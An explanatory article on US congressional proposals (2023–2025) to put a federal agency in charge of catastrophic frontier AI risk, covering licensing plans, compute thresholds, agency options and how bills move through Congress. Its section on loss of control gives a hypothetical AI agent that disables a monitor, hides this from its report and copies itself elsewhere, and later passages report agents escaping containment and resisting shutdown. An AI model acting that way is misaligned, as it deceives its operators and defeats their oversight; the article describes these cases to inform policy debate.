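# Congressional Bills to Put a Federal Agency in Charge of Catastrophic Frontier AI Risk, 2023–2025

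## What Congress was deciding, and how a bill becomes law

Between 2023 and 2025, members of the United States Congress proposed four plans to make a single federal body responsible for catastrophic risk from the most capable artificial intelligence systems. One plan would have required developers to be licensed. The others would have created a safety review office in the Department of Commerce, made an existing government testing institute permanent, or set up a mandatory testing programme at the Department of Energy. As of early December 2026, none is law.

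"Catastrophic" here means harm on a national scale or worse, such as an engineered epidemic, a long failure of the power grid, or an AI system that its makers cannot stop. Congress debated many other AI problems in the same years, including copyright and children's use of chatbots, but mostly separately from these risks.

### Frontier models, misuse and loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because that definition is relative and a company needs to know whether a law applies to it, drafters have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A developer can estimate that number before training begins, but nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. Compute is only a proxy for ability, however. As training methods improve, developers get more ability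 out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold becomes a worse measure of how dangerous a model is.

The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which the Federal Register (2023) published that November, adopted it provisionally. Two of the later bills, both introduced in the U.S. Senate, kept it. Senator Mitt Romney's group introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Biden's order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the maximum.

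Two quite different risks from such a model might justify a federal agency. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm and the system does what the person asks. For example, a man who wants to poison a crowd might ask a model which chemicals to buy and how to handle them, and get good advice.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, in a way they cannot readily correct or stop. It can happen without anyone wanting harm. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to finish a large computing job by morning. A monitoring program keeps interrupting the job, so the agent switches the monitor off, leaves this out of its report, and copies itself to another machine so that a restart will not end its work. The omission from the report is also scheming, which means an AI system deceiving its designers or operators.

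Biden's order already separated these dangers in its examples of dangerous abilities, with one heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, another for offensive hacking, and a third for "evasion of human control or oversight."

The distinction can be unclear in practice. An AI system might break into a hospital's network because a criminal told it to, or to use the hospital's computers for some unrelated task. Both cases require the same skill, so a test of hacking ability is relevant to both. But a test for misuse typically measures how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The Romney bill included that comparison under the name "baseline risk". The comparison is little help with the agent and its monitor, because that case involves no malicious person. A tester would have to watch what the system does when it has a task, some freedom and an obstacle.

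Outsiders can misuse a model only after it is released or stolen, but a developer can lose control of a system internally, months before any release. Both Senate bills define "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody, so a power that applies only at deployment may come too late to prevent such a loss of control.

### What a statute can let an agency do

Congress can give an agency powers ranging from publishing guidance, the weakest, to a veto. Biden's order had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards laboratory inside the Commerce Department, write guidelines for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its flaws. A developer can ignore guidance without breaking any law, although customers and courts may come to treat following it as a sign that a company is careful.

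An agency can also test the models of developers who volunteer. This lets its staff examine the model itself, not just the company's account of it, but the company still chooses which model to offer and when, and can stop participating. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

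When an agency can compel information, companies cannot choose to stay silent. Under Biden's order, companies developing the largest models had to tell the government about their training plans, security, red-teaming results, and who held the model weights. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so copying them is, for most purposes, copying the model.) Officials who depend on such reports learn only what the developer has found, so a developer that has not looked very hard for problems has less to report.

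Compelled testing deals with that weakness. The Romney bill would have made developers run a government-designed evaluation and send in the results. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make them take part in a government testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Both approaches need officials who understand the systems, and under the second, companies would also have to trust the government with their most valuable secrets.

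These measures produce knowledge, but they don't stop a model from being released. To do that, Congress has to give an official the power to block release after reading the results. Licensing goes further by barring a developer from building or releasing a covered model without the agency's permission, which the agency can refuse or later withdraw. The difference matters most when an agency is slow, short of staff or unsure. If the agency does nothing, the developer can release the model under a blocking power but not under a licensing system. Licensing therefore gives the public more protection when a regulator is overstretched, but it also gives developers more to fear from that regulator.

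Bills do not always fit this ladder neatly. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would forbid a developer to release a model while refusing to take part in testing, but it would not let the Energy Department reject a model for poor test results. The ladder also leaves out pressure that has no statute behind it. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued a new executive order on advanced AI, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the resulting system as "de facto" licensing. In mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not be sure which models it covered.

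### The starting point

When these proposals began, no statute made any agency responsible for catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The findings in the Romney bill cite testimony from a September 2023 Senate hearing that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond" to extreme risks from such models. Even without a responsible agency, a government can have considerable power, because presidents can use older laws written for other purposes. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the most capable American models were offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. But there was no law that gave an office this job, set out what it could demand of every developer, and kept it in place from one president to the next.

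President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, was the nearest substitute. Its reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing the models it covered. Until Commerce set its own technical criteria, the rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

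The order also divided the work among agencies. NIST wrote guidance, Commerce collected reports, and the Energy Department built tools to test for nuclear, chemical, biological and other threats. The order's reporting section gave Commerce no power to reject a model.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden issued it. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda that Trump cancelled together. A follow-up order in the Federal Register (2025) directed his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order.

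That is the usual weakness of executive action, and it is the case for codification. Codifying a body that exists only by executive action means writing it into statute, so that a later administration cannot simply close it. The obvious candidate was the AI testing body inside NIST, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

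### The path of a bill

A statute is harder to undo than an executive order because it is much harder to make. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the usual route a bill takes and notes that many bills do not follow it.

A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, which receives a number beginning with H.R. or S., and the chamber refers it to a committee. The Senate nearly always chooses the one committee that handles the bill's main subject. The Romney bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, even though Hawley and Blumenthal wanted their programme at the Department of Energy.

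Referral to a committee means very little, because committees receive far more bills than they can work on and the chair decides which ones get attention. The important step is markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The Congressional Research Service notes that committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win a majority. In September 2026, Commerce chair Ted Cruz said his committee was working on a possible AI markup, but added, "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

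A bill that clears committee joins a list of measures eligible for the floor, but many are never taken up. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills are considered. In the Senate, the majority leader usually proposes taking up a bill but has fewer ways to force the chamber to consider it. If no senator objects, the Senate can take it up quickly. If one does, supporters normally need three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes, to end debate, and they may need them twice, once to take up the bill and again to reach a final vote. Neither party held 60 seats in 2023 or at any time since, so a contested AI bill needed votes from both. This is one reason so many of these proposals had a sponsor from each party.

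Both chambers must then pass identical text, and the president must sign it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but rarely does.

Members often avoid much of this process by attaching their measures to a must-pass bill, which is one that Congress has to enact. The best-known example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law setting defence policy. By fiscal 2025, Congress had enacted one for 64 fiscal years in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and partly for that reason members frequently attach bills to it that belong to other committees. An AI proposal in the NDAA needs no floor time of its own, but the people negotiating the defence bill must approve it. They can drop a provision that one chamber has already passed and list it afterwards under "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted".

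Finally, a bill must pass both chambers before its Congress ends. Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill stays pending through recesses and from the first year into the second. Unfinished bills die when that Congress adjourns for the last time, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress* (2016) explains. This happens no later than noon on 3 January of the next odd-numbered year, when the Congress's term ends. The Romney group introduced its bill on 19 December 2024, fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is still formally pending, with about four weeks left before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A sponsor can reintroduce a dead bill in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts again at committee referral.

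### Frameworks, drafts and bills

What newspapers call an AI bill may be a framework, a discussion draft or an introduced bill. A framework states what its authors would like a law to do, often in only a page or two. It has no legal text, so no committee can mark it up, and readers have to guess at the details. A discussion draft has legal text, which its authors circulate for comment before they commit to it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a discussion draft that would override state AI laws for three years, which Roll Call covered in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, Roll Call was counting it among the bills already introduced. Only an introduced bill has a number and a committee, and only an introduced bill can become law. Its sponsors have also formally put its exact definitions before Congress, which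 is not true of a framework or a discussion draft.

The four proposals include both frameworks and introduced bills:

- September 2023 (framework): Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley; a new independent oversight body to license developers.
- April 2024 (framework) and 19 December 2024 (bill): Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues; in the bill, an AI Safety Review Office in Commerce.
- April 2024 (bill): Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and colleagues; a permanent AI Safety Institute inside NIST.
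- 29 September 2025 (bill): Senators Hawley and Blumenthal; an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at the Department of Energy.

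## 2023: The Blumenthal–Hawley plan to license AI developers

The licensing plan came from the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Both were former state attorneys general who believed that Congress had allowed social media companies to do serious harm by not regulating them. They held three hearings on AI between May and September 2023. Four days before the last one, they published a one-page framework for a law requiring companies to get a federal licence to develop the most capable models.

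### Altman asks for a licence

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified on 16 May 2023, less than six months after the company released ChatGPT, and asked the senators to regulate companies like his. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall big companies ever coming before it to plead for regulation.

Altman's clearest version of the plan is in the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senator John Kennedy had told the witnesses to stop talking in concepts and name two or three rules. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, and independent experts would audit the results. He suggested testing, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape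 onto other computers. The plan therefore included licensing to prevent loss of control from the start, although the senators spent most of that morning on elections, jobs, copyright and children.

Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license a reactor before anyone can build it. He wanted an agency that could put an AI developer out of business. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, wanted a cabinet-level organisation and preferred the Food and Drug Administration as a model. Under his plan, a developer would have to show that a model's benefits outweighed its harms before offering it to 100 million people. This is stricter than Altman's plan in one respect. A fixed set of tests will miss any ability that nobody thought to test for, but if the developer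 has to make the case for safety, outside scientists can point out gaps in it.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with both men. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones, and to build on existing agencies. When Graham asked whether a new agency was necessary, she said she didn't think so, though she later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine needing one. Regulating uses makes sense for a hiring tool, but it is harder with a general-purpose model, as Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out, because the same system can write a joke or help with election fraud. It is harder still with loss of control, where the system causes harm by doing something nobody chose to use it for.

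Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw its line. Altman said training compute was the easiest measure, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the line by what a model can do, and offered two off-the-cuff examples, manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour and helping to create new biological agents. That line would match the danger more closely, but it is awkward to apply when the licence is supposed to come before the model exists. Altman also told Hirono that he wanted licences not for the models of 2023 but for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

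Both future sponsors sounded doubtful about agencies. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientists. Hawley thought that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they are supposed to watch, a problem known as regulatory capture, and he preferred to let people sue. When Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade or more, Hawley asked whether he thought they would be slower than Congress.

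### The July witnesses on loss of control

*Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), the transcript of the 25 July hearing, has far more about loss of control. Blumenthal opened by announcing that he now favoured some kind of regulatory agency. He wanted it to write rules and also to invest in countermeasures against "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios", such as an AI system that resists attempts to turn it off.

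Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had spent most of the previous decade studying how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. He explained that the problem is usually that a system pursues a fixed objective its designers have specified badly. For example, companies trained social media algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms learned to manipulate users. He said the problem is worse with large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because nobody knows what their objectives are. These models learn to imitate people and probably absorb human goals in the process.

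Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, told the senators that malicious users could cause severe harm with AI, and that a system whose strategies conflict with human values could do so without anyone intending it. He calculated that good regulation might make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely, but he didn't explain the calculation, so the number is best read as a strong opinion. He also thought the remaining risk justified separate research on defences by non-profit laboratories.

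The most concrete evidence that day was about misuse. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described six months of work with biosecurity experts. They had found that existing models could fill in, incompletely and unreliably, some of the steps in making a biological weapon that textbooks leave out. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in the rest within two or three years. He expected the danger from truly autonomous systems to come somewhat later. No witness described an actual case of a developer losing control of such a system.

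The witnesses did propose specific ways to handle such a case. Russell wanted a compulsory kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or replicates itself. He also wanted the government to take a model off the market if it broke certain rules, until the developer could show that it would never break them again. One of his reasons was that the threat of a recall would push companies to spend some of their own money on understanding their systems. No agency could match their funding. By his figures, investors were putting about $10 billion a month into companies trying to build AGI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. Amodei supported recalls because he thought the science of testing was so young that someone would eventually pass an unsafe model as safe.

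Blumenthal asked whether the law should require "safety brakes", Microsoft's term for developers' ability to terminate their systems. Amodei thought that made a lot of sense. Blumenthal then pointed out that aviation has a system for reporting accidents, while an AI company that discovers something alarming can keep it to itself. All three witnesses nodded when he proposed a duty to report.

### The framework, clause by clause

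Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023. Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces the full text of the framework, which has five short parts, the first of which is about licensing.

Companies would have to register with an "independent oversight body" if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models (the senators' example was GPT-4, then OpenAI's best) or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. This combines Altman's focus on what models can do with Montgomery's focus on how people use them. A small firm selling face-matching software to the police would have to register with the same body as OpenAI. Its officials would have to deal both with catastrophic risks, such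 as an engineered epidemic, and with facial recognition, which can seriously harm individuals but isn't a risk of that kind.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether registering means getting permission. The clause has "Licensing Regime" in its title, but its opening sentence requires companies only to register. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) took the stricter reading, that only licensed companies could work on models like GPT-4. A later reference to "companies seeking licenses" supports that reading.

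To get a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents. These conditions concern how a company runs itself but set no standard for the model. A developer could test a new model carefully, find that it gives excellent advice on making nerve agents, document the results, and still meet the testing condition. The senators deferred the question of whether the oversight body could refuse a licence in such a case.

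They also seem to have intended to license companies rather than individual models. Once licensed, OpenAI could have moved from GPT-4 to a far more capable successor without applying again, unless the eventual law required it to.

The oversight body could audit companies seeking licences. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider giving state attorneys general "concurrent enforcement authority", so that they could enforce the federal rules without waiting for federal regulators. The body would also report on AI's technical progress and its effects on employment. Its staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, a response to Hawley's worry about regulatory capture and to officials' habit of taking jobs in industries they have just regulated.

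The second part covers liability and shows more of Hawley's influence. The oversight body could enforce the law against AI companies, and individuals could sue them, when their systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or "otherwise cause cognizable harms", meaning harms that a court will recognise. Congress would make clear that AI is not covered by Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress would also directly prohibit some harms that had already appeared, including sexual deepfakes of real people and election interference.

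The remaining parts have less to do with catastrophic risk. One would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. Another would make developers disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. That part also calls for a public database of models, significant incidents and AI failures that cause harm.

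The last part, on consumers and children, would require "safety brakes" for AI in high-risk situations. In July Blumenthal had used that term for the power to shut a system down, but in the framework it means telling people when AI is making decisions about them and giving them a right to human review of the result. Those measures would help someone denied a mortgage by an automated system, but would not address a system that resists being turned off.

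The framework has large gaps, even for a one-page document, though Blumenthal invited criticism of it. It contains no compute threshold and no list of dangerous abilities, so beyond the GPT-4 example a company would have to guess whether it was covered. It sets no test for refusing a licence and does not mention withdrawing one, though Altman and Graham had both asked for that in May. The senators wanted a new, independent oversight body but did not name it, say who would run it, or give it a budget. The missing budget is odd given Blumenthal's warning about agencies without money or scientists.

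### Could it have reached loss of control?

The framework never mentions loss of control, and the subject had nearly dropped out of the discussion by the hearing on 12 September. Blumenthal's opening statement, published by his office as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, listed privacy breaches, civil rights violations, deepfakes, impersonation and hallucination (AI systems inventing facts), and referred generally to products that endanger the public. Tiber Creek Group's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a memo on the hearing, lists topics from children's safety to intellectual property, but not loss of control. One witness, William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, did raise the subject, testifying that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction.

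Some of the clauses are still broad enough to cover the risk of a model escaping or disobeying its developer. A regulator could have decided that "risk management" includes that risk, and that "pre-deployment testing" includes Altman's test for self-replication. This would have been a reasonable reading, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already testing their models for something similar, as Blumenthal had noted in July. Auditors could then have checked whether a company had done those tests properly.

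Timing is a bigger difficulty, because an agent may switch off its monitor long before release. The framework doesn't define deployment, so a bill based on it could have counted a company's internal use of its own model as deployment. If the bill had counted only public release, the testing condition would have applied too late.

The duty to report adverse incidents looks like the most useful clause here, because it applies whether or not a model is released. But if "adverse" means that somebody got hurt, the case of the agent and its monitor would go unreported, since the only result was that a program stopped running for a night. A regulator would most want to know about near misses, and a bill would have needed to include them by name. The liability clauses are even more limited in this respect, since without an injury there is nobody to sue. They might still make a company more careful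 beforehand, which was Hawley's argument for lawsuits in general.

The framework omits several of the July proposals: a kill switch, a power to recall models, and the research into countermeasures that Blumenthal had called for in his opening remarks. Drafters could have restored them in a bill, but a bill that followed the framework's text closely would have dealt mostly with misuse, discrimination and consumer protection. Whether it covered loss of control would have depended on how the oversight body interpreted a few general phrases.

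### Capture, open models and vagueness

The sponsors took capture more seriously than any other objection. They answered it partly with conflict-of-interest rules and partly by not relying on the agency alone. In July Blumenthal called private lawsuits a very good check on captive agencies. State attorneys general would be a further check, since a federal regulator too friendly with OpenAI could not stop them from acting. These measures address corruption and favouritism reasonably well, but they do less about the agency's dependence on developers. Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and an honest official who doesn't understand a test result still has to take the developer's word for it.

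Licensing can also favour big companies even if the agency is impartial. Altman said in May that a company like OpenAI could handle a regulatory burden that a smaller one couldn't, and Marcus worried about rules that kept out small competitors while achieving nothing else. Altman proposed setting the threshold high enough that only a few leading companies would be above it. The framework's example of a model that would need a licence was GPT-4, which was at the frontier in 2023, but by 2026 much smaller and cheaper models could outperform it. Read literally, the licensing requirement would by then have covered a great many developers, including some of the small firms that Altman wanted to spare. To cover only the frontier, the threshold would have had to rise with the technology, and the framework has no mechanism for raising it.

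Developers of open models publish the weights for anyone to download. Supporters argue that this speeds up research and keeps a handful of companies from controlling the technology. But the developer can't see how people are using the model, so it would struggle to report incidents, and it can't take the model back. Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a company running its own model can cut off an abusive user or change what the model will do, but loses both abilities once it releases the weights. He thought the open models of 2023 posed limited risks but worried about those that would come two or three years later. Bengio, who had supported open-source software for his whole career, reached a similar view, and stressed that only a tiny minority of code was dangerous enough to hold back. The disagreement is about when a model becomes so dangerous that being unable to withdraw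 it outweighs the benefits of sharing it. The framework doesn't mention open models, so it is hard to say whether Blumenthal and Hawley would have licensed them, restricted them or left them alone.

Some who were sympathetic to licensing also found the plan vague. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, noted that its director had told a House committee that a new agency to license AI might be necessary. But it wanted definitions of safety, responsibility and harm first, because a regulator can't license companies until it knows what they are supposed to prevent. The sponsors could fairly reply that they would settle those definitions when drafting the bill. Other critics thought that existing laws were enough. Blumenthal answered in September that nobody had treated Congress's rules for airline and drug safety as a reason to have none for cars or medical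 devices.

In May 2023, Altman had also listed falling behind China among the dangers of creating an agency, and this concern seems to have mattered more to him later. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged a different Senate committee in May 2025 to take a hands-off approach, a notable shift for Altman in particular. The reversal is slight evidence against a popular theory from 2023 that OpenAI wanted licensing to shut out competitors, since OpenAI had even more competitors by 2025. But Altman may simply have been responding to the change of president.

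### The Section 230 bill, and the bill that never came

The year ended without the detailed proposal Blumenthal had hoped for, and the two senators do not appear to have introduced a licensing bill afterwards. Their subcommittee kept working on the subject. In September 2024, according to Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Google about oversight of the industry. Blumenthal and Hawley's next bill on frontier AI, introduced in September 2025, instead proposed a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

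Blumenthal and Hawley did turn one part of their plan into a bill, before the framework existed. In June 2023 they introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have stopped companies from using Section 230 as a defence in cases about generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). Hawley called it the first bipartisan Senate bill to put safeguards around AI development. Its practical effect might have been modest, because Altman had already told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection, and a chatbot's answer is more the company's own output than something a user has posted. But the bill would have settled the question without years of litigation.

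In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act by unanimous consent. The bill would have created no agency and required no licences, but Ted Cruz of Texas, a fellow Republican, objected, blocking the request. The bill died with the 118th Congress in January 2025.

### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

The idea of a new agency returned in a much stricter form in September 2026, after the White House had rejected mandatory licensing. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence and a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce it. This time the main reason for the bill was the risk of losing control of AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders's announcement referred to an incident in which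 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, looking for answers to their assignment.

Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also counts if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Both definitions would cause problems. The first covers very capable systems whether or not they are dangerous, and by late 2026 a lawyer could at least argue that some existing models met it. The second addresses the danger directly, but nobody has a safe way to test whether a system could overthrow a government.

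The bill would also pause work on other advanced systems, defined as those trained with 10^25 operations or more. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order and in the Romney and 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bills. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would begin at once and last until the department had a full staff and clear rules. A president who disliked the department could therefore prolong the pause by not hiring anyone, though the AI companies' allies in Washington presumably would not want that. After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

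The Casar–Sanders proposal would fill many of the gaps in the 2023 framework. Developers would have to submit plans before building a system and get final approval before its public release. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include deceiving humans, modifying their own functions and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. Individuals who broke the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

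Some people who share the sponsors' fears thought this went too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Casar acknowledged that others, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement but would not delay the pause until one was reached. Casar replied to those who preferred voluntary commitments that no other industry sets its limits according to its own tolerance for risk.

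Blumenthal had a Republican partner in 2023, and Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill without one.

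## April 2024: Commerce, Energy, an interagency body or a new agency

On 16 April 2024, four senators published a framework that listed four bodies that could do the licensing: the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, a committee of several agencies, or a new agency. The senators were Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Democrat from Rhode Island, and Angus King, an independent from Maine. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, published seven months earlier, had not specified which agency would do it.

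Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent their framework to Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and to the three senators who led the Senate's AI working group with him. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, an announcement from Reed's office, they called it the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks from advanced AI and invited comments by 17 May.

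### Four kinds of weapon

The U.S. Senate letter (2024) that introduced the framework focuses on the development of biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. It also mentions disinformation, fraud, bias and lost jobs, but leaves them to other legislation. Most of its evidence concerns misuse. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, for example, had testified that a small group working in secret with powerful AI could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. The senators conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the necessary information online, but they worried more about a single tool that would bring it together for people with no expertise.

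They also cited an experiment in which a chatbot produced instructions for a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Yet the framework's four risks did not include radiological weapons, which the group added to its bill in December.

The framework would have covered only models that developers trained with more than 10^26 operations and that were either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators meant this to cover only future models, and expected the regulator to review the threshold regularly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, commented that the computation needed for a given level of ability was halving about every eight months. At that rate, developers could have matched a 10^26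 model of April 2024 with a tenth of the computation by the summer of 2026, and the new model would have been exempt unless the regulator had lowered the threshold.

### Hardware, development and release

The framework would have imposed requirements at three points. At the first, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would have had to report large purchases or heavy use and verify who their customers were, especially foreign ones. The regulator could then have learned of a large training run even if the developer didn't report it.

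Developers would have to notify the regulator before starting training. They would also have to build in safeguards against the four risks and follow cybersecurity standards to keep anyone from stealing the model or leaking it early.

Finally, a developer would need a licence to release the model. An evaluation would first consider only whether the model's safeguards against the four risks were sufficient. The 2023 plan had set no standard for the model itself. Licences would be tiered, so a low-risk model might be approved for open-source release, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers or restricted public use.

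The tiers were a sensible way to handle open models, but a mistake in the open-source tier would be permanent. MIRI pointed out that anyone with the weights can quickly and cheaply remove a model's safety training. It wanted the regulator to judge open models as if they had no safety training, which would probably have put the most capable ones in a stricter tier.

### The four candidates

The framework gives only a sentence or two in favour of each home:

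- **An interagency body** could draw on specialists across government while keeping the agencies in contact. Its model would be the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks.
- **Commerce** could use NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.
- **Energy** has expertise in high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories, and has long experience with classified information.
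- **A new agency** might suit risks that "do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions".

Whichever Congress chose, the body would need weapons and security specialists, whom other agencies could lend, and skilled AI scientists and engineers.

### Commerce

Commerce had a head start because Biden's order had already put it in charge of collecting developers' reports, and the AI Safety Institute was inside NIST, one of its agencies. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security also had experience that NIST lacked in refusing licences to technology companies and investigating those that broke the rules.

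Supporters of this choice have mostly wanted to build on existing institutions. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the institute's successor, CAISI, inside NIST and having it coordinate the response to AI crises. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that frontier developers already work with CAISI to test models before release. That cooperation would help a regulator, though developers may also like CAISI because it has no power to stop them.

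Nicholas Reese, a professor at New York University, said in PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say* that Commerce and NIST were not "set up as 'oversight' agencies" and that Congress would have to change their authority by statute. The senators already wanted a statute, so this legal objection is easy to meet. Changing how NIST works would be harder, because its scientists rely on companies to share information voluntarily, and companies might share less with people who could block their products.

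Commerce also exists partly to promote American business. An official there who refused a licence to OpenAI would hold back a company the department is supposed to help compete abroad. Commerce already faces this conflict with export controls, which cost American firms sales, so it doesn't necessarily rule the department out. But whoever runs the office would probably come under pressure because of it.

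Even a compulsory test at Commerce could be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a later plan under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. The plan would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with them.

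### Energy

The best argument for choosing the Department of Energy is its nuclear expertise. To judge whether a model gives accurate advice on building a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the right answer, which is usually classified. The department's scientists know it, and they have secure places to run the test.

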